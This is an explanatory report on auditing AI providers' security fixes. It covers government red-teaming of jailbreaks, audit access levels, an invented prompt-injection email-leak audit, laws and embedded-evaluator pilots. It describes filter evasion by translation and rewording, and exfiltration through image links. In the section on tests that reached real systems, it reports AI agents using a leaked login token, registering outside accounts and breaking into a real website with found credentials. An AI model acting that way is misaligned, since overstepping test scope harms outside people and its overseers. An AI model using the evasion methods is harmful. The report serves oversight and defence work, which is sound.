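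The two institutes confirm the collaboration but say almost nothing about the fixes. The British institute, AISI, says in a short post, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (13 September 2025), that it had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of safeguards. The American statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (25 September 2025), credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements but doesn't describe any. Both refer readers to the companies, and neither mentions the one-day fix or a retest.

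These statements are still some evidence, because both institutes directed the public to the companies' posts, which they probably wouldn't have done if they thought the posts seriously misrepresented their work. But the institutes depend on the companies for voluntary access, which gives them a reason to be tactful. OpenAI also influenced what the testers looked for by supplying the harmful biology queries they used. This was practical, because testers needed examples of what OpenAI's policy prohibits, but they could have missed a weakness that those queries didn't expose.

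Secrecy is easy to justify for the biological jailbreaks. Some would probably have worked again with only small changes, and a public retest would have required dangerous questions and answers. The public also has no access to the prototypes, helpful-only models and monitor reasoning needed to repeat the work. The case for secrecy is weaker for CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had already described in outline. CAISI could have published the date of the fix and the number of attempts that failed after it, without explaining how the attack worked.

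CAISI publishes some security research. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* discusses a contest, organised with the testing company Gray Swan and others, in which participants attacked AI agents. The British institute regularly publishes evaluations of named models. Both bodies could therefore publish short retest results under their own names, if their agreements with the companies allow it.

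### Fixes and retests in 2026

OpenAI published less flattering results in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. It reported that UK AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent.

OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem, which OpenAI did not explain. OpenAI said the launch version blocked all the verified severe jailbreaks from separate tests by other outsiders, but that does not show that it blocked UK AISI's. Even testers with inside access can judge only the system the company gives them, which in this case was apparently the wrong one.

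GPT-5.6 followed in July. OpenAI gave UK AISI the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policies and immediate feedback on how the classifiers labelled each attempt. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

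That forecast is more informative to customers than a statement that OpenAI had patched every report, because it suggests that the underlying weakness remained. It doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards had deteriorated since 2025. UK AISI was testing protection against biological misuse then, and hacking is harder to filter because defenders legitimately ask for much of the same help as attackers.

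OpenAI also gave four private testing organisations access to the monitor's reasoning and classifier labels for GPT-5.6. It says it mitigated all their findings before launch. In September, OpenAI claimed that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and cited internal and external testing.

More companies now give the two governments access. The American arrangements began with memoranda of understanding, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (CAISI was then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute). MeriTalk dates these agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to August 2024 and reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. UK AISI expanded its work with Google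 DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft, including safeguard testing, in May 2026. By October UK AISI was tightening the security of its own tests, after agents in one of them acted against real people and organisations.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers often gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also cover tests after release and work in classified settings. NIST says they support "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement does not commit CAISI to publishing retests, or require companies to wait for a retest before telling customers that a flaw is fixed.

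## What access an auditor needs to judge a fix

The government testers at OpenAI and Anthropic could switch safeguards off and see how a filter had scored an attack. Researchers disagree about whether auditors need that much access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that black-box access, which means only sending inputs and reading outputs, is not enough. Within weeks, Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, disagreed point by point in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

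### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access covers a model's internals, including its weights and activations. Outside-the-box access covers related material, such as code, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" lists five weaknesses of black-box audits. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. They can't study a filter separately from the model it guards. Their results depend on the questions they choose, and a developer who knows those questions can change the answers without fixing the problem. Methods that explain a decision from inputs and outputs alone are often unreliable. And when a black-box audit finds a failure, developers learn little about how to fix it.

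O'Neil accepts the points about filters, explanations and repairs as facts but doesn't think they are flaws. In her view, an auditor decides whether something is going wrong, and other people find out where. An auditor who also earned money from repairs would have a reason to look for problems she could fix. O'Neil rejects the point about guesswork because she doesn't make up inputs. She collects all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. If a system consistently passes a good set of tests, she doesn't mind how it reasons.

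The dispute is partly about terminology. O'Neil gets her data from companies, or through regulators who require it, and Casper and colleagues would probably call that outside-the-box access. The researcher who reported the invented email leak has no such access.

If an algorithm treats black patients badly, an auditor can find the harm in past records because it has already happened. But a security flaw may leave no trace until an attacker finds it, and the attacker will send whatever works instead of a typical email. Historical data are the best evidence of who was exposed before the fix, but they can't show how a new filter handles an attack that nobody has tried.

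O'Neil is also right about the narrowest question, which is whether the reported email still leaks data. An auditor needs only enough attempts on enough accounts to answer it. But to judge whether the fix will hold, she has to know what the provider changed. A reviewer who knew the rule behind OpenAI's August 2025 fix could have foreseen ZombieAgent without sending any queries.

The case for white-box access is weaker here. An algorithm that uses a model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output, can search for attacks much more efficiently than trial and error. That would help an auditor test a filter or a retrained model, but not a rule that strips image addresses from answers. To judge a repair, Casper and colleagues ask for details of the change itself, such as the new training data and both the old and new weights.

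*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the middle position that every audit needs at least black-box access, and that when auditors need more is an open question. It sets this minimum because black-box tests give concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. It goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, since a chatbot's staged rollouts, account flags and routing can give an auditor a different system from the one other people use. But the minimum is sound, because without a live test, a provider's records show only what the provider meant to do.

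### Three levels of access

Two papers in January 2026 tried to define access more precisely. Stephen Casper co-wrote both, as well as the 2024 paper, so they are not independent endorsements of it.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, deal with tests of whether a new model could, for example, help someone build a weapon. They consider access to the model, information about it and time separately, since a company may be generous with one and not with the others. They then combine them into three levels:

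- **Access Level 1:** Testers can query the model, read its written reasoning, use a helpful-only version and turn the filters on or off. They also receive the system prompt and figures on how well the filters perform.
- **Access Level 2:** Testers can also train the model further on their own data, see the probabilities behind its words, and see how the filters respond to each prompt.
- **Access Level 3:** Testers can also inspect the model's internals, test the filters on their own, and see the filters' thresholds and the attack prompts that the company used in its safety work.

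At the lower two levels, testers get at least 20 business days, which the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. In practice they often get less. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the testing organisation METR had three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025, and that SecureBio had eight days for two versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

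Charnock and colleagues think Level 2 is "clearly within reach" for leading companies. They know of no outside evaluator who has had white-box access to a closed model, though they had only public information to go on.

Even Level 1 access would help someone auditing a fix, because she could switch the filters off. But these levels are for judging new models, and none of them includes a dated record of changes, the build from before a fix, or activity logs. So an auditor with Level 3 access could examine the model's internals and still not know when the provider stopped the email leak.

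### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question of how much confidence an audit justifies. Its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to whole companies.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can catch | What they can miss | Readiness and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries, filter switches, a few internal documents | Glaring gaps and basic safeguard failures | Anything the company conceals | Now; $300,000 to $600,000 |
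| AAL-2 | Months; some model internals, incident records, staff interviews, removal of any safeguard | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027; several million dollars a year |
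| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception by a company with large resources | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Perhaps late 2027; several million dollars a year |

The dates are forecasts from January 2026, and the cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all companies at the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Some of the paper's 48 authors are from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI systems and could gain work if companies adopted the proposal. Most of the 48 have not endorsed every claim in the paper.

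The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the important one for judging a fix. At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word about what it has deployed. At AAL-2, they check that customers get the same model the auditors tested, using statistical signatures much like outside researchers' change detectors.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to the prompts, filters or routing around an unchanged model that make a correct audit misleading within days. They propose that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on and lapse when any of those conditions changes.

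They also warn against judging a company by its best-protected product. A fix can work well on the web but be missing from a phone app, as OpenAI's early check on web addresses was.

### Guidance for evaluators, and who wrote it

Governments, OpenAI and an industry body have all published guidance for outside evaluators.

The governments' document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. It covers only automated tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of safeguards and of AI agents, which would be most of an auditor's work in judging the email fix.

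Some of its advice still applies. It recommends that evaluators record the model version, the provider, the settings and whether safeguards were on. It also recommends that they use roughly 70% to 80% of their examples to refine a test and hold back the rest for the final result. An auditor can split variants of an attack in the same way.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends testing safeguards against the strongest credible attacker within a stated budget, including any tools that attacker would build. When UK AISI attacked GPT-5.5, it used OpenAI's own coding agent to build a program that kept applying a jailbreak across turns, even after blocks. By that standard, sixty emails written by hand are a fair test against a casual attacker but a weak one against someone who can automate the search.

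Under OpenAI's playbook, evaluators should also report the model, tools, safeguards and number of attempts, subject to security and confidentiality concerns. They don't have to show that the system they tested is the one customers use, or report what access the tested company refused. Both omissions benefit OpenAI, which is one of the companies that evaluators test.

A report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading AI developers, describes its member firms' practices. It does not cover broader auditing or regulatory compliance. The report distinguishes between checking a company's own tests, applying independent methods, and supplying expertise the company lacks. An auditor judging a fix would do the first two, rerunning the provider's tests and then trying her own attacks.

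The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should receive only "the minimum information necessary". That limits leaks, but an auditor often can't tell what she needs until she starts looking. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen an investigation as problems emerge. The Forum concedes that documents show how a company intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in use.

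### The least access for each question

The table lists the minimum access needed to answer each question about a fix. Its entries are inferences from these proposals and the ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude Code cases.

| Question | Least access needed | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Was anything changed? | Black-box access, plus results from before the fix | If the attack rarely worked, a few failures prove little, and only a dated change record can settle the matter |
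| Which layer? | A dated change record, and a way to switch each safeguard off to check it | A filter, a retrained model and a new prompt line can all produce the same refusal |
| Does the fix cover variants? | Black-box access to show that it doesn't; a description of the fix and many private attempts to support a claim that it does | Clean results cover only the kinds of attack that the auditor tried |
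| Did it weaken something else? | Black-box access to the old and new builds | Without the old build, she can't tell new faults from old ones |
| Is it still in place? | Repeated black-box tests and notice of relevant changes | Each test covers only the day she ran it |
| Who was exposed before? | Release dates and activity logs | Testing today's assistant can't identify last month's victims |

Answering these questions doesn't strictly require the model's weights. The weights would be most useful if the provider had fixed the flaw by retraining, because the auditor could then use them to search for variants of the attack that still work.

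### The email flaw in a confidential audit

In the invented example of the assistant whose summaries could leak salary data, an outside researcher found in early March that the reported email no longer worked, but that a French translation of it made the assistant leak data in 18 of 60 attempts. The provider now hires an auditor. She signs a confidentiality agreement and works on a separate copy of the assistant, with made-up mailboxes and a simulated internet that records every outgoing request. The figures that follow are also invented.

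The provider first shows the auditor its change record. On 26 February, the provider gave a tenth of accounts a new filter for malicious emails, and by 2 March every account had the filter. On 1 March, the provider also added a line to the system prompt that forbids the assistant from following instructions inside emails.

She can check this record because the provider kept the old build. She runs both emails 200 times on each of four versions:

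| Version | English email leaks data | French email leaks data |
|---|---|---|
| Old build | 100 of 200 | 96 of 200 |
| Old build with the new prompt line | 62 of 200 | 64 of 200 |
| Old build with the new filter | 0 of 200 | 94 of 200 |
| New build, with both | 0 of 200 | 60 of 200 |

The filter stops the English email but has almost no effect on the French one. The prompt line makes both emails less likely to work but stops neither. The outside researcher saw only the bottom row.

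The auditor also gets the filter's scores. The filter blocks any email that scores above 0.80. The original English email scores 0.97 and the French one 0.12. An English rewording that failed in all 60 of the outside researcher's attempts scores 0.82, so it only just triggers the block. The auditor changes a few words, which lowers the score to 0.74, and the data leaks on the third attempt.

She tells the provider, which makes a second repair. By 20 March it has retrained the filter in more languages and added a rule that removes outside images and links from every email summary.

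The auditor now needs attacks the provider hasn't seen. Before the audit, she wrote 400 variants on her own computer, using different languages, attachments, calendar invitations and ways of sending data out. She used 300 to explore and kept 100 back. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without her consent, and the provider has agreed. They also suggest planting distinctive text in the tests so she can check later whether a model was trained on them.

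The auditor sends each of the 100 remaining variants once, and none leaks data. If they are a fair sample of attacks of this kind, she can be 95% confident (one-sided) that fewer than 3% of such attacks would succeed. She then switches off the rule about images and links and sends the variants again, and nine leak data. The assistant still follows some hidden instructions, so an attacker who found another way to send data out could exploit this. An outsider could not have switched off the rule and would have seen only the 100 failed attacks.

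To check whether the fix broke anything else, the auditor sends the same 1,000 ordinary emails through the old build and the repaired one. Not counting the missing pictures and links, the old build mishandles four emails and the repaired build mishandles 19, most of them legitimate requests to forward invoices.

The auditor needs records to find out who was exposed. Release notes show that summaries began to display images on 14 October, so the flaw lasted a little over five months. She writes a search for past answers that contained outside image addresses with unusually long endings. The provider runs it and gives her only the counts, so she never reads customers' mail. The search finds 75 leaks from the outside researcher's tests and three from two other customers' accounts. The logs go back only 90 days, to 20 December, so nobody can say what leaked before then.

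All of this concerns the copy. The auditor therefore compares the copy's settings with the release record for the live service, and repeats the main attacks from ordinary accounts that the provider can't identify. Her public statement could read:

The auditor, whom the provider chose and paid, examined the repair of a flaw that let a malicious email take text from a user's mailbox. The flaw existed from 14 October to 20 March. A first repair, completed on 2 March, did not stop attacks in French. Since 20 March, the web app has removed outside images and links from email summaries, and none of 100 new variants of the attack took data from the repaired version. The assistant can still follow instructions hidden in emails, so the flaw could return if the assistant gained another way to send data out. The repair also makes the assistant mishandle ordinary email slightly more often. Logs, which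 go back only to 20 December, show leaks from two customers' accounts, and the provider has told both customers. The audit did not cover the phone apps. Its conclusions no longer hold if the provider changes the rule about images and links or gives the assistant new tools.

The statement leaves out the filter's threshold, the scores and the wording of the variants, so it helps an attacker very little. The provider's board would get the full report, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and in some cases a regulator would too.

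### Leaks, trade secrets, cost and independence

A provider might worry that an auditor would leak its secrets. The email audit avoids the most damaging leak, because the auditor never handles the model's weights. She sees the filter's scores but doesn't get a copy of the filter. For more sensitive material, Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire, records of which files an auditor opens, and reading rooms on the provider's premises. Casper and colleagues describe another proposal, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.

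Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass secrets to competitors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. That is plausible, but an auditor who works for several providers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Specialised hardware might eventually allow audits in which the auditor can't see the company's model and the company can't see the auditor's tests. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in public use.

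Cost is a more serious obstacle. AAL-1 audits start at $300,000 each, and at that price, auditing just 30 of the unpublicised Claude Code fixes that Backslash Security counted would cost $9 million. Auditing one fix should be much cheaper than auditing a company, especially if the provider keeps a test copy ready, but nobody could audit every fix this way. Providers could reserve full audits for flaws that may have exposed customers' data and publish dated change records for the rest.

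Independence is harder to arrange. In the example, the provider chose and paid the auditor, who may hope for more work. Brundage and colleagues don't want payment to depend on the result, but they think this rule isn't enough. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and they call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on those companies. Rules in other industries treat an audit firm's independence as threatened when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. With so few frontier companies to audit, a specialist firm could easily exceed that limit.

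One easy safeguard is for auditors to report what the company refused to show them. Brundage and colleagues go further. They want auditors to do as financial auditors do and draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds something without a good reason. If the provider in the example had refused to search its logs, the auditor could have written that she had no basis for saying customers were unharmed.

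### Tests that reached real systems

Testing can also harm people outside the company. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of two external hacking tests that summer.

UK AISI began one of the tests on 25 July. It told AI agents to break into a simulated network, turned off the filters that block hacking requests, and gave the agents internet access so they could fetch tools as a real attacker would. It didn't explicitly tell them what they were allowed to do online. UK AISI found 19 events that went beyond the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub login token that another agent had left in public view and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, though there is no evidence that any real system contacted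 it. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

The testing company Irregular ran the other test. It told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them some. A target's invented name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. The model also found login credentials and used them to operate the site.

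Irregular paused the evaluations, added safeguards to its test environment and began writing a paper on safer practice. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring, and when a test must stop.

An email audit is less dangerous than a hacking test, but the auditor deliberately runs a version of the assistant that leaks data. The made-up mailboxes and simulated internet protect other people, provided that none of the invented addresses exists outside the simulation. She should also set limits in advance on what the assistant may do, and have someone watching who can stop the test. Tests on the live service need more care because the assistant can reach the real internet. For those, she should use only her own accounts,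 invented mail and a server she controls.

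## What laws, contracts and public commitments require

In the invented audit of the email leak, the provider chose to show its change record, keep its old build and let the auditor publish a statement, though very little in law would have required it to. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States address extreme dangers from the most powerful models, such as help with making biological weapons, and a stolen salary figure is far less serious. Data protection law applies to the leak only once personal data has got out. Whether an outside researcher may retest a repair and publish the result depends mostly on contracts, which the provider usually writes.

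### European law

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers to test these models, including by attacking them, and to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office. Providers must also keep each model's technical documentation up to date and show it to the AI Office on request.

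Serious incidents under the Act include deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so a large email leak might count, but a flaw that a researcher demonstrated only on her own mailbox probably would not.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a compulsory retest. But the Commission can use the power only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and the Act's confidentiality rules could keep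 much of the result from the public.

A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out how providers can meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. The safety chapter concentrates on four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signatories promise to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and to update a model's safety report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. They also promise to bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

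The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with ordinary security flaws, so it looks more promising for an email leak. It covers products with digital elements, which include software that people install. A chatbot that runs only in a browser is generally not covered, but a phone or desktop app is. The Act also counts the maker's servers as part of the product if the app needs them for one of its functions. On that reading, the same server-side fix could fall under the Act for people who use the app but not for people who use the website.

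Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Radware knew of no real attack that used ShadowLeak, and Microsoft reported none for SearchLeak, so neither flaw would have required a warning even if the Act had applied.

Manufacturers will have a wider duty from 11 December 2027. Once they release a security update, they will have to publish what flaw it fixed, which product was affected and how severe the flaw was. If Anthropic shipped a fix like the one for Claude Code's hostname flaw after that date, it would probably have to publish a notice.

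The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires more than any of these once a leak has happened. The organisation responsible for the data must record every breach and what it did to remedy it. It must tell the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and it must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. When a company uses an AI provider to process its mail, the company usually has these duties, and the provider must tell the company about any breach. In the invented audit, these rules would cover the three leaks from two customers' accounts, but not a flaw that nobody had exploited, however serious.

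### American state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety plan, and a report whenever they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define that phrase, and Abraham and Bucknall want to replace such triggers with measurable ones. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on catastrophes but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

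Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An annual audit could reveal that a fix had never worked, but only if the audit covered that fix, and by then the flaw might have been open for months. In California, two bills introduced in 2025 concern oversight of AI developers and auditors. SB 813 proposed private bodies that could certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. As introduced, neither bill would have required a provider to hire someone to retest a fix.

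The table applies four questions to the laws already on the books. The last column, on the email leak, is an inference.

| Law | Record the fix? | Report it to an authority? | Publish it? | Let an outsider test it? | Does it reach the email leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Only as part of the model's documentation | With a serious incident | No | The Commission or its experts | Only if the harm is serious |
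| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, from December 2027 | If attackers are exploiting the flaw | Yes, from December 2027 | No | In installed apps, perhaps |
| GDPR | Yes, after a breach | Usually, after a breach | No, but people at high risk must be told | No | Yes, if personal data got out |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | With a critical safety incident | Not for individual fixes | No | No |

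None of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell Radware what it changed in August 2025. Most of them would probably not have covered Microsoft's audit-log flaw either, because a missing log entry is not itself a leak.

### What a researcher may retest and publish

A researcher who retests a jailbreak is usually breaking the provider's terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users to bypass safety measures, and six of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that might also restrict benchmarking. The researcher therefore needs an exception, usually from a bug bounty or disclosure policy. These policies cover only the flaws the provider has decided to accept, and the flaw in Schwartzman's case was not one of them.

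Bounty programmes also require confidentiality. OpenAI's 2023 disclosure policy required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company authorised its release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of the report. Radware published the ShadowLeak flaw 92 days after reporting it. Such a delay protects users while engineers fix the flaw. It is harder to justify once the provider has marked the report as resolved and the remaining question is whether the fix worked.

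Some bounties allow no publication. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards and put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy makes sense for instructions about pathogens, but it also means that a winner who later found that her jailbreak still worked could warn only OpenAI.

OpenAI gives itself more freedom to disclose flaws it finds in other companies' software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI first reports a flaw privately and usually waits for the vendor's consent before going public, but it may disclose without consent in some circumstances. It also generally stays out of other companies' bounty programmes. Its reports typically name the affected versions or the range of code changes, information that outsiders rarely get about ChatGPT.

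Invited testers sign stricter contracts with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from several. One lets testers use their findings for research, but they must submit every publication to OpenAI for written approval. Findings from non-public models are confidential, and these models include any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the time the testers want to publish. Another contract exempts academic results from confidentiality if they come from a publicly available version, and it ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets.

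Under terms like these, the auditor in the invented case could probably publish her clean results for the repaired assistant, since customers use that version. But the provider could treat the leaks she found with the rule about images and links switched off as confidential, because no customer ever used that configuration. The public would then see the clean results without the leaks that qualify them. OpenAI writes that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy and never makes payment depend on the results, and it lists several reports that testers published after review. This is some evidence that it does not use the clause to suppress findings, though the public can see only the reports it approved.

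### Proposals for a safe harbour

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies give independent researchers a legal and a technical "safe harbour". A company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It would also promise not to suspend their accounts for the testing, or at least to offer a fair appeal. Companies worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants.

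The technical part matters more than the legal part to someone testing a fix. A researcher who follows the rules is unlikely to be sued, but bans are routine, as OpenAI's own ChatGPT Agent testers found. If she loses her account after the February tests, she can't repeat them in March and compare the results.

In 2025 a larger group, again led by Longpre, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than classic security bugs, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every company it might affect. Such a centre could have warned the makers of similar agents about Guan's attack on coding agents at GitHub. Without one, they had to learn about it from the researchers or the press.

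OpenAI and Anthropic both have disclosure policies that promise, within a limited scope, not to pursue researchers who follow them. The EU's code of practice goes further. Its signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and not to retaliate legally or technically against them for testing the models or publishing their findings. A signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024, but it protects only evaluators who study systemic risks and meet the company's published criteria. Someone who tests a French translation of a malicious email on her own account would probably not qualify.

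### The September pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. That summer, both companies' AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems.

Later that month, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all of it.

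Under the accord, the internal team must make sure that "any issues are remediated", and the board committee has the same task, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The outside auditor assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended, which could include retesting a repair if the company agrees. Reports go to the board committee, and the quoted commitments do not require anyone to publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories planned to work out standards among themselves.

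The choice of auditor is already in dispute. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose a valuable partner if its report is unfavorable.

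### What evaluators have been allowed to see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving the testing organisation METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published, because they feared losing trade secrets.

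OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the agreements from the assessors' side. The table compares the terms and includes an earlier trial by METR and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* covers that trial.

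| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can challenge redactions in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Like an employee's, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
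| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary; no independent disclosure of what OpenAI redacted |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with approved staff contacts | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| OpenAI with Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can redact; nothing about internal-only models |

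METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of these for judging a fix. METR's staff could presumably look up what changed and when, and Anthropic couldn't stop them from publishing that a fix had failed. Without customer data, METR couldn't search mail logs for victims itself, but Anthropic could run the search and hand over only the counts, as the provider did in the invented audit.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment. It will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and will give the full text to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers can at least see the limits under these terms, but the ban on results from internal-only models would hurt an audit of a fix. A repaired version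 is internal until the company releases it, and a test copy with one safeguard switched off may never become public.

Rules about publishing what staff say could matter even more. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentioned over lunch that a new filter recognises only one wording of an attack. Apollo would have to reproduce the failure itself or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, while evaluators can still use what they hear to decide what to test.

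Critics compared this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Internal messages might be the only place where an engineer wrote that a security fix was temporary. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

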